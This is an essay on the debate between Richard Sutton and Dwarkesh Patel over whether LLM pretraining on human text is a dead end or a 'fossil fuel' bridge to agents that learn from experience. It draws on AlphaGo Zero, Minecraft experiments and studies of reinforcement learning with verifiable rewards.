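# Pretraining as a fossil fuel: Dwarkesh Patel's reply to Richard Sutton

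## Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly disagree about whether large language models (LLMs) are the right starting point for machines that learn from their own experience. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Sutton thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point, but Patel thinks they are workable. He compares human text to fossil fuel, which can run out but still power a civilisation until it reaches its next source of energy.

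Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In July 2026 he left the company Keen to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Patel, as he says himself, is not an AI researcher. He expects superintelligence by 2030, and defended that expectation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

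Patel's interview with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, came out on 26 September 2025 and runs for an hour and six minutes. Patel replied on 4 October with a short essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). The phrase "dead end", which people often attach to Sutton's view, is Patel's. He used it in the episode's title, the written introduction and a chapter heading. Sutton never uses it in the chapters about language models. Sutton said that trying to get by without a goal was "exactly starting in the wrong place", and he also called the success of neural networks at language surprising and impressive.

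### Four kinds of learning

Pretraining is the first and largest phase in making an LLM. The network reads human-made text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another) to make the actual next token more probable. For example, from text containing "17 × 6 = 102", the network learns to continue "17 × 6 =" with "102".

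Imitation learning means learning to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Pretraining is a kind of imitation learning if the writer counts as the demonstrator and the next token as what the writer did. If most writers had got the sum wrong and written 112, a perfect imitator would also write 112.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner finds 102 by trial and error instead of being shown it. It tries 96 and gets no points, then tries 102 and gets one, which makes it more likely to try 102 again. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final reward.

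RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this method to an LLM, usually after pretraining, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working, and the program compares the last line with 102. If they match, training makes the whole attempt more probable, including the working. In 2025 the AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that RL on language models had "finally worked", but with conclusive results only in mathematics and competitive programming, where answers are easy to check.

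### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's objection to LLMs grows out of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay he wrote before they became famous. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. During a project, researchers treat the available computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in what people already know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than one project, far more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

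His first case is chess, where the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence agency DARPA, entries based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less knowledge of speech and more computation. Each time, Sutton wrote, built-in knowledge helped in the short term and pleased the researcher, but then hit a plateau and even got in the way, until a breakthrough came from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning.

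Sutton thinks researchers need "fancy algorithms" as well as computing power, provided the algorithms scale with computation. He restated this in 2026 on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, where he appeared with his co-founder and former student. His 2019 essay also said that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks that in practice they always have. He went further with Patel, calling the lesson an empirical observation about one stretch of history that need not hold for the next seventy years. This large concession leaves the lesson as a strong precedent, which cannot show by itself that LLMs will fail.

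People cite Sutton's essay for LLMs as readily as against them. Cook, in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, came to it through two articles about language models, one of which called Grok 3 "Another Win For The Bitter Lesson". This reading is understandable, since nobody writes grammar or chemistry into an LLM by hand; one general procedure learns both, and learns more of them as computation grows. Sutton's account of speech recognition also supports it, because he credited deep learning's success partly to "learning on huge training sets", which for speech means recordings of people. The case against LLMs rests on the end of the essay, where Sutton asked for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A pretrained LLM contains a great deal of what people have discovered. The two sides disagree about whether building knowledge in means only writing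 it by hand or includes getting it from people by any route.

In 2025, Sutton told Patel that it was "an interesting question" whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they use massive computation and keep improving with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to perform better and scale further. If they do, LLMs will be one more example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

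By 2026, Sutton was calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example. On the positive side, he said in a conversation with Sequoia Capital, they allowed an enormous scaling-up of computation and produced much more capable systems. On the negative side, the internet is finite, the world is vastly bigger than what people have stored there, and reliance on human knowledge "eventually holds us back". His argument has hardly changed since the earlier interview, though he credits LLMs more explicitly. The negative side is still a forecast, and Sutton hedged it ("it seems like it could be").

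### The agent Sutton wants instead

A month before the interview, the abstract of Sutton's talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025) said that AI had largely "lost its way" and needed agents that learn continually, with world models and planning. He gave Patel the reasoning behind this. An agent experiences a stream of sensation, action and reward throughout its life, and intelligence is changing those actions to get more reward. Knowledge is also about the stream: what will happen if the agent does something, or which events tend to follow which. Because each piece of knowledge amounts to a prediction about the stream, the agent can check it against what comes next for as long as it runs.

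Sutton leaves open what the reward should be. In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is getting pleasure and avoiding pain. He would add a reward for coming to understand one's surroundings better.

The agent has four parts. The policy picks an action for the current situation. The value function scores how well things are going. Perception builds the agent's sense of where it is now, and the transition model predicts the result of each possible action.

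Patel wondered how such an agent could pursue something like a start-up company, where the payoff may come once in ten years. Sutton answered with chess. The only reward that counts is the win, dozens of moves away, but the value function predicts the long-term outcome at every position. When the player captures a piece, the prediction goes up, and the rise itself reinforces the capture at once, without waiting for the end of the game. This is temporal difference learning, one of the techniques that made Sutton's name. In its standard form the learning signal is

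δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the predicted value before the move, V(s′) the predicted value after it, r any reward received in between, and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. During a chess game r is zero, and with no discounting the signal is just the change in the prediction. Suppose the player's estimated chance of winning stands at 0.50 and a capture lifts it to 0.65. The move then earns +0.15 on the spot. If the new position later proves worse than it looked, a negative signal lowers its value, and the same capture earns less the next time. A founder who signs a first big customer is in the same situation, on Sutton's account: success has become more likely, and that rewards the steps which led there.

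The value function learns from reward, while the transition model learns mostly from everything else the agent senses, because any sensation can confirm or contradict a prediction about what an action would do. Sutton calls the transition model the agent's "physics of the world", but he includes other knowledge too, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton for the recording. In a July 2026 talk, reported in Chinese by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he said that he reserves the word "model" for this component and considers it a misuse to call a mere neural network a model. He said a proper model should be able to predict whether taking a certain job would make him happy.

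That usage explains much of the friction in the interview. Patel remarked that LLMs have the best world models anyone has built, and Sutton disagreed with nearly every word. Sutton treats the next token as an action, something the system should say. In his view, learning to predict it well therefore gives the system a policy copied from people, but no knowledge of how the world will respond.

### Patel's restatement in four charges

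When the interview came out, Patel summarized Sutton's position in a single point, that LLMs cannot learn on the job. Eight days later, in the essay, he presented four criticisms as a fuller "steel man", the strongest version he could build of a view he does not share.

1. LLMs learn nothing during deployment, although running them for users takes up most of the computation that goes into them. They learn only in a special training phase, which is itself wasteful, since it uses the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience.
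2. All their learning depends on human data, which is hard to increase. This is "kind of true" even of RLVR, because people build the environments and decide which skills the model should practise there.
3. They acquire a model of what a person would say next, and no true world model of how the environment changes in response to actions. They therefore lean on human concepts. An LLM with all the text up to the year 1900 as its training data would probably not come up with relativity.
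4. They cannot learn on the job. Continual learning, in which the weights go on changing during normal use, needs a new architecture. Once that exists, agents will need no special training phase, and today's LLMs will be obsolete.

The complaints that deployment is wasteful and that language models can't learn on the job both start from weights that stay fixed after training. Sutton certainly holds the second. He told Patel that people become useful at work by meeting their own particular part of a world too big for anyone to teach in advance. Patel added the argument about waste. Sutton doesn't argue from the share of computation that goes into deployment anywhere in the chapters on language models, and Patel gives no figure for it. Sutton did call LLMs inefficient in energy and computation in a July 2026 interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), but he blamed hardware that moves data back and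 forth between memory and processor.

The point about human-built RL environments also goes beyond what Sutton said in the interview. Patel raised an AI model's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and asked why the same method could not extend to other domains. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to standard planning, whereas in the empirical world an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. He accepted that in mathematics the system has a goal, which is to find the proof. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, came closer to Patel's version in 2026, when he talked to Sequoia Capital about synthetic data, which is training material that programs generate. Javed asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. Somebody still has to decide which data are worth having, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

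Relativity does not come up in those chapters either. The thought experiment is weak evidence because Patel reports no trial of it, and it conflates two reasons why such a model might fail. One is that its data contain only human concepts, but Einstein had also learned the physics of 1900 from other people. The other is that the model has no means of forming new concepts, which Javed emphasized when he himself brought up Einstein. In Javed's account, a person who shifts a paradigm first accumulates existing knowledge, then builds new abstractions from experience and plans with them. He considers that skill "totally missing" in current systems. On this view, starting from human text would not necessarily prevent a model from shifting a paradigm.

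Patel's list also leaves out two complaints that take up much of the interview. The first concerns goals, since Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve them. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the LLM's goal, Sutton answered that it does not count because predicting tokens does not influence them. The second complaint concerns generalisation, or how training on one thing changes behaviour on another. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error, will find some solution to the training problems, but in Sutton's view nothing in it favours a solution that carries over well to new ones. Patel replied that many designs can meet the same coding specification, and that programmers were finding coding agents' choices better and better. Sutton credited the researchers, who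 fiddle with a system until it generalises. His reply is hard to refute because it would explain any success an LLM might have.

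## Human data as a fossil fuel, and culture as its human counterpart

Patel took the comparison between human text and fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported on Sutskever's December 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". He added that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He still expected existing data to take AI further, according to *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, and named agents and synthetic data as what might come next.

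Sutskever meant that the supply of human data will run out. Patel agreed, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Fossil fuels are not renewable either, he wrote, but civilisation needed them as a "cheap, convenient and plentiful intermediary" to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants.

1. Human data is finite.
2. AI needs human data to reach the stage at which systems learn mainly from their own experience.
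3. Systems at that stage can do without human data.
4. So relying on human data now is not a dead end.

Sutton accepts that human data is finite and has long predicted systems that do without it, but he disputes that AI needs human data to get to that point. Patel also assumes, without saying so, that the supply of data will last until the new systems exist and that researchers will be willing to switch to them.

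### How much human data is left

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that developers will have nearly used up the good public text between 2026 and 2032, 姚 (2026) reported in *大模型竞争进入下半场*. The shortage is much worse in some languages than in others. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets. Unlike oil, more data can be made to order, but it costs AI companies far more than the early web did. Snorkel AI used to sell data-labelling tools and now sells finished datasets, for which experts set the rules and software generates many of the examples. 姚 reported that the company's valuation tripled within a year to more than $3.5 billion.

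In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Jerry Han measured how much better data has contributed to pretraining. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better data cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gap may be narrower for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text and so gain less from careful filtering. Patel and Han also point out that the main benefit of new designs was making very large training runs possible.

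They compare the models of 2019 to small sailboats and today's to container ships, and ask, "are we running out of cargo?" If synthetic data cannot extend the supply of data, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall. They have "no active reason" to expect this, but they did not test synthetic data. So nearly a year after his essay, Patel was treating whether the data would last as an open question.

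Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed figures that bear on it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives "102" a probability of 0.5 after "17 × 6 =" scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 scores 0.11.

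Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that OpenAI's newest model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

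These figures are evidence against the idea that pretraining had already stopped producing gains. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) interprets them this way, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. But a falling loss is little evidence of how much unread text remains, because more computation, better algorithms, a better mix of old data or a good deal of synthetic data would all lower it. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code could lower the loss without any new prose.

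The sudden acceleration may partly be OpenAI catching up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed a pattern in the same chart that fits this account: GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. On gw's account, the slow years reflect OpenAI's own difficulties more than a shortage of text, and whether or not gw is right, the supply of text has lasted so far.

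Sutton and Javed don't believe synthetic data can replace human data. When Sequoia Capital's Sonya Huang suggested in 2026 that laboratories were using synthetic data to get beyond the "fossil fuel" of the internet, Sutton called that "just a big mistake". He argued that the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it, so the program generates data about a small and partly wrong world. For example, he wanted to know what the investors in front of him were thinking, and he couldn't learn that from a simulation. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. An engineer would have to work out how such a drone should fly before generating useful training data for it.

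Huang objected that the newest self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, and that this works well. Javed answered that engineers had to notice where the simulation differed from the road and correct it. He also wants agents to learn from simulators, but he wants the agents to build and correct those simulators themselves, using their own experience. His answer is a strong objection to the hope that synthetic data will make experience unnecessary. It weakens Patel's argument less, because Patel needs synthetic data only to extend the supply of human data until something better arrives. Board games are an exception to Javed's point, since a program can simulate them perfectly.

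### Go with and without human games

Patel's main evidence that AI can outgrow human data comes from the game of Go. The original AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. David Silver and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0, partly because it also had a better network and a simpler training method. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared those improvements but had started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on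 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day the self-taught network played better. This is good evidence for Sutton's distinction between doing what people do and finding out what works. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the success of learning without human games made him "feel vindicated", though he added that it could have gone either way.

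AlphaZero, the system Patel names, extended the method to chess and shogi in 2017. His remark that it used much more computation than AlphaGo is true of training. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's networks on 50 graphics processors over about a month, and used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate AlphaZero's games. To play, however, AlphaGo Zero used four of these chips, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee used 48.

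Patel concludes that human data is not necessarily harmful, and that at enough scale it just stops helping much. AlphaGo supports him, since it started from human games and still became superhuman. But Go fits the fossil-fuel comparison poorly. Patel calls fossil fuels "absolutely crucial" to what came after them, while AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without learning from human games. DeepMind's researchers surely learned a good deal from building AlphaGo, but that is a different kind of help from training data. On this evidence, human data was a convenient but unnecessary way to reach superhuman play early.

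It is much harder to say whether the same holds outside games. In Go, the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, a computer can play millions of games in days, and the winner is always clear. Nobody can found a company millions of times to learn which strategy works. Where attempts are slow and costly, a learner that starts from random behaviour may never stumble on a success, so human examples are far more useful. We therefore can't conclude from AlphaGo Zero whether human data is needed in medicine or business. Patel expects that someone will eventually invent a general method that starts from nothing and beats every system trained before it, but he denies that the first artificial general intelligence has to work that way.

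### Whether researchers will switch

In the interview, Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with an LLM and let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing is wrong in principle with starting from human knowledge and adding scalable methods later, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad." He thinks people become psychologically locked into the approach that uses human knowledge, and others with more scalable methods overtake them, though he said the psychological part was speculation.

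The fossil-fuel comparison does not refute Sutton's view and may even support it. People built power stations, pipelines and cars around fossil fuels, and they still burn them decades after the first solar panels went on sale. A resource can be necessary for reaching the next stage and still delay it. Human data would then be delaying the next stage of AI, which is a milder criticism than saying it is the wrong place to start.

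DeepMind doesn't fit Sutton's rule well, because it started with human games and published a system without them nineteen months after the match against Lee. Its researchers may have been unusually easy to persuade, since Silver, who led the work, had been Sutton's student. OpenAI's case is less clear. Mowshowitz concludes from its loss figures that nearly all its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. A company attached to human text for its own sake would probably not have moved its effort in that direction. But all those models began with pretraining, so OpenAI hasn't yet faced the choice that Sutton thinks people get wrong.

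By 2026 Sutton was speaking more warmly about prior knowledge in general. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He also imagined people copying an existing robot, with everything it had learned, and letting the copy keep learning, rather than training each new robot from the internet. The copied knowledge would be a very large prior, and Sutton welcomes it. He objects to a prior that comes from human text and then stops changing, so he and Patel disagree less than the interview suggested.

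### Infants, squirrels and seal hunters

Patel also compares pretraining to the way people learn from one another. When he said in the interview that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." Sutton sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it hears only the sound and has to learn by trying how to move its tongue and lips. This differs from pretraining, where the text contains the exact token the network should have produced.

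Sutton added that animals have no basic learning process called imitation. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, yet they learn all about their world. He argued that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

Patel replied by citing the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom he had interviewed. Someone living in the Arctic has to know how to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat without being poisoned. No individual could reason all of this out. A culture finds the method over many generations, and young hunters learn it by copying their elders, perhaps with small changes of their own. Sutton agreed with the whole account, but he considers this kind of learning "a small thing on top of" trial and error and learning to predict.

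Patel and Sutton disagree more about what a theory of intelligence should explain than about how people learn to hunt seals. Patel wants to know what lets people, unlike squirrels, get to the moon, while Sutton wants to know what people and squirrels have in common. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* complained that the two had talked past each other for this reason, since Patel was thinking of science and engineering and Sutton of infants.

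Research on children supports Sutton for the first weeks of life and contradicts him later. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed 106 infants gestures such as sticking out the tongue, at four ages up to nine weeks. The infants were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else, although defenders of newborn imitation dispute the analysis. Older children imitate a great deal. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children copied the useless steps, which counts against Sutton's claim about animals. When the box was transparent and they could see which steps were useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, but the children still copied them. Copying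 every step wastes effort on a puzzle box, but it is the safe policy for a novice who can't tell which step keeps seal meat from being poisonous.

Patel acknowledges in his essay that a child is not much like an LLM. People do not learn their culture by predicting the next token, and they do not go around collecting a well-defined reward either. He suggests that pretraining might be to cultural learning what a plane is to a bird. The comparison with cultural learning shows that an intelligent learner can depend heavily on what others have already found out, but not whether predicting text is a good enough way to absorb that knowledge.

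It also fits poorly with the comparison to fossil fuel, because culture isn't used up the way coal is. Each generation passes it on and adds to it. People have also never stopped needing it, and a physicist today depends on inherited knowledge more than a seal hunter did. If machines are like people in this respect, human data may be even more necessary than Patel claims, and there is less reason to hope that machines will eventually do without it.

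Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared pretraining with evolution instead. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), he objected that the animals Sutton uses as examples do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra is soon on its feet and running because evolution has prepared its brain for it. It could never do this by moving its muscles at random until it earned a reward. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so in Karpathy's view they use pretraining as a crude replacement, and get something more like a ghost of human writing than an animal.

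Patel replied in June 2026 that the genome is too small to hold anything like a set of trained weights. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes. A network with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, more than 2,600 times as much. The genome can therefore encode a plan for building a brain, along with drives and ways of learning, but not a large store of facts about the world. The zebra shows that such a plan can still include some ready-made skills, so Karpathy's point holds for running, though not for knowledge of history or chemistry.

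The reply also counts against Patel's side, because it means animals become competent from a far smaller inheritance than an LLM receives. This is consistent with his essay, where he had already written that evolution produced an agent that learns from reward and can choose when to imitate, whereas AI companies have built a pure imitator and hope to turn it into an agent with goals by adding reinforcement learning. He conceded that this reversed order might not work.

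## How imitation can prepare a model to learn from reward

Whether training in this order can work depends on what a network carries over from imitation into training with reward. Patel calls this a prior, meaning what a learner brings to a task before it gets any feedback on it. In the interview he suggested that imitation gives LLMs a good prior because it lets them get some answers right, and later training can build on those. Sutton disagreed, objecting first to the word "prior".

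Sutton told Patel that a prior is a hint or initial belief about the truth, so there has to be a truth for it to describe. "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth," he argued. Ground truth is the fact or outcome used to check a prediction or an action. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so people can give an agent prior knowledge about what to do, and the agent can check it. But when an LLM says something in a conversation, Sutton argued, it gets no feedback about what it should have said, and without a goal nothing counts as the right thing to say.

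In his essay, Patel accepted that predicting text teaches a model only what a person was likely to say, but he thought it mattered more whether this training helps the model learn from ground truth later. He compared the objection to imitation to telling someone who is pasteurizing milk to stop boiling it because they want to serve it cold. Heating the milk is still a step in preparing it.

Patel has the stronger argument here. A learner can form its first beliefs before there is any ground truth to check them against, as long as there is one when the task arrives. Nobody grades the arithmetic in pretraining text, but most writers get 17 × 6 right, so the network comes to favour 102. Once a program starts checking answers, that preference serves as a prior about which answer is correct. Sutton's objection still holds where nobody has defined success, as in most ordinary conversation.

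Patel and Sutton disagree over "world model" partly because they define the term differently. Sutton's usage requires that a system be trained specifically to predict the results of its own actions, and Patel concedes that nobody trains LLMs this way. But he thinks the term should depend on what a system can do, not on how it came to do it, so both can be right about the same network. Their factual disagreement is over whether a network that predicts well has also learned the rule behind what it predicts. Without that rule, it will go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

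The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes a test of this. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the orbits of planets, then checked whether it had learned the underlying law. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that it had not. The model came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each simulated planetary system. This supports Sutton's suspicion that good prediction does not guarantee understanding. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because their training text states Newton's law many times and they do not need to infer it from orbits.

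### Imitation as reinforcement learning one token long

Patel also argues that imitation and RL are not different in kind. He calls imitation "short horizon RL" with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it guessed. His argument is partly correct mathematically.

Let π(y) be the probability that the network gives to token y, and suppose the text really does continue with y. Imitation tries to raise log π(y), so it moves the weights along the gradient ∇log π(y), the direction in which log π(y) rises fastest. In the RL version, the network draws a token at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token is y and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is π(y), so on average the weights move along

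∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y).

The average RL update has the same direction as the imitation update, but it is multiplied by π(y), the probability the network gives to y. It is half as large when π(y) = 0.5 and a thousand times smaller when π(y) = 0.001. In the second case, the network draws some other token in about 999 tries out of 1,000 and gets no reward, and in the simplest form of RL its weights then don't change. A reward of 1/π(y) instead of 1 would cancel the factor and make the two average updates identical. Imitation is therefore equivalent, on average, to one-token RL with a reward that is larger when the network gave the right answer a lower probability.

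Reward also tends to remove the variety that imitation preserves when writers disagree. Suppose seven writers in ten answer 102 and the other three answer 112. A model trained by imitation learns to answer 102 with probability 0.7 and 112 with probability 0.3. A model that gets a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen writer does best by always answering 102.

Patel's claim is right about the direction of learning, but it leaves out two other differences between imitation and RL, search and consequences, which are the ones Sutton cares about. In imitation the learner sees the answer, so it can learn from a token it would never have produced, whereas in RL it has to find the answer first. A wrong guess in pretraining also has no consequences, because training carries on from the token the writer used. In a longer RL episode, a wrong step stays in the working, and the model has to continue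 from there. When Patel tried the comparison in the interview, Sutton answered that training data that shows the learner what to do is never available in normal life.

### Why reward needs a first success

Having to find the answer is also the best argument for imitating first. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and training allows 64 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

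1 − (1 − p)^64.

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds is about 0.006%. It rises to 6% if the chance per attempt is one in a thousand, and to 47% if it is 1%. Many RLVR methods compare attempts and make the better-than-average ones more probable and the others less so. If all 64 fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

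A network with random weights would succeed far less often than one time in a million. If it picks each token at random from 100,000 options, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10^50. AlphaZero could start from random play because one side usually wins when it plays against itself, whereas random attempts at a mathematics problem may all fail. Patel writes that RL could not have produced today's mathematical and coding models from scratch, "or at least we don't know how to do that yet."

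In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes RL as a way of making synthetic data, because the model learns to predict its own successful attempts much as it learned to predict web text. Patel says AI companies also need huge numbers of demonstrations by human experts, because RL needs a first success to learn from. For example, lawyers write realistic merger documents and consultants write exemplary market research. Each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

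This strengthens the case for a prior, but it also helps Sutton. If every new skill needs fresh demonstrations, developers have to keep buying human data rather than using it as a fuel only to get the system started.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Two experiments with the video game Minecraft show how useful a prior can be, and that a better algorithm can replace it. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground, which takes thousands of actions in the right order.

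In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI taught a network to play Minecraft by imitation. They paid people to play while recording their keystrokes and mouse movements, then used the recordings to train a separate network to infer the players' actions in about 70,000 hours of online video. The main network learned to copy those actions. They then trained it with RL, rewarding it for collecting the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, the network found diamonds in about a fifth of its ten-minute episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5% of them. A network trained with the same rewards but from random initial weights earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably, which is usually the first step.

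Danijar Hafner and colleagues later trained a system to obtain diamonds without any human data. The system, DreamerV3, which they described in *Nature* in 2025, learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises on predicted sequences of events. The result isn't directly comparable with the OpenAI experiment, because DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. Its designers also rewarded it for each of twelve milestones, so they still gave it a good deal of information about the route to a diamond.

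Patel can point out that in 2022 success depended on the prior. Sutton can answer that the prior was making up for a weak algorithm, and that a learned transition model of the kind he asks for replaced it. DreamerV3 seems to conflict with Sutton's 2026 statement to Sequoia Capital that AI has no examples of systems that learn a model and then plan with it. But he immediately added that there was probably some odd counterexample, and Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

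### Whether reward adds anything new

If RL only makes a model better at producing answers it could already produce, then imitation sets the model's limits as well as its starting point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before RLVR (the base models) and after it. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar tests on coding and on problems with images.

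Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models did better after RLVR when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On one competition set, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RLVR model could.

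A model that gets hundreds of tries at a numerical answer may guess it by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of them, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass a series of tests.

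They found that distillation, in which a small model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, did enlarge the set of problems the small model could solve. Sutton would not expect imitation to add new abilities where reward had failed to. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned to reason largely through RL.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, published in June 2026, is the most direct reply. It tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, including problems from a benchmark not used in training. This gain did not show in the overall pass@256 score because the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number of problems. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult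 benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. On a problem the base model rarely solves, training may produce many wrong attempts before a right one, and the model can commit to a wrong approach in the meantime. This explanation fits the tendency of reward to remove variety. It also suggests that the losses come from how developers apply RL and might be avoidable.

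What counts as a new ability is less clear than either side suggests. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, there is a 77% chance that it will fail all 256 attempts in a test, making the problem look unsolvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows how such a problem can become solvable in practice without any new kind of step. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. If RLVR raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The base model could already perform every step, but the trained model can now do something that, for practical purposes, the base model couldn't.

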